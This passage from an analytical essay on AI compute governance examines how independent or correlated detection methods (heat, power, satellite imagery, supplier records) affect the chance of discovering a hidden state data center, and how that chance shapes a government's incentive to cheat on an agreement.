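If the four methods all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is only 40 percent, and three of them add nothing. The 40 percent figure is invented, but the gap between the two results shows how much the combined chance depends on whether the methods share weaknesses.

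Detection methods often fail together because the state hiding the data center chooses the site. Suppose there are four methods, each with a 70 percent chance of success at half of the possible sites and a 10 percent chance at the other half. On average, each method works 40 percent of the time. A state that picked a site at random would face a 67 percent chance of discovery, but a state that knew which sites were better for hiding would face only a 34 percent chance.

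Checks for heat and power use are the most likely to fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, since a data center that looks like an ordinary building may still use a suspicious amount of power. That is true of a building on its own, but a nearby smelter or large dam explains the cooling equipment, the warm water and the power lines. Putting the data center in an old mine beside cold water also removes the signs of digging. More efficient chips reduce a site's heat, power use and floor area together.

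In a country that makes its own accelerators, one government may control the chip factory, the customs service and the power company, and can falsify all their records. Informants and intercepted messages both become scarcer if few people know the site's purpose and they rarely communicate with outsiders.

The verifier also benefits because avoiding one kind of detection can make another easier. A host that burns gas on site avoids the grid's records but must remove 250 MW of heat instead of 100. A remote valley has fewer witnesses than a factory district, but any new road or power line there is easier to notice. The most useful combination for the verifier is probably a physical detection method and evidence the host doesn't control, such as a foreign chip maker's sales records. Baker and colleagues note that data centers also need many specialized parts besides chips, so other suppliers'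 documents could reveal a hidden data center wherever it was built.

The chance of discovery also affects whether a state tries to cheat at all. In a simple model that Parshall uses, a rational government cheats only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

With four independent detection methods and an 87 percent chance of discovery, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 6.7 times the penalty. If the methods all fail together and the chance of discovery is 40 percent, the gain only has to exceed two-thirds of the penalty.
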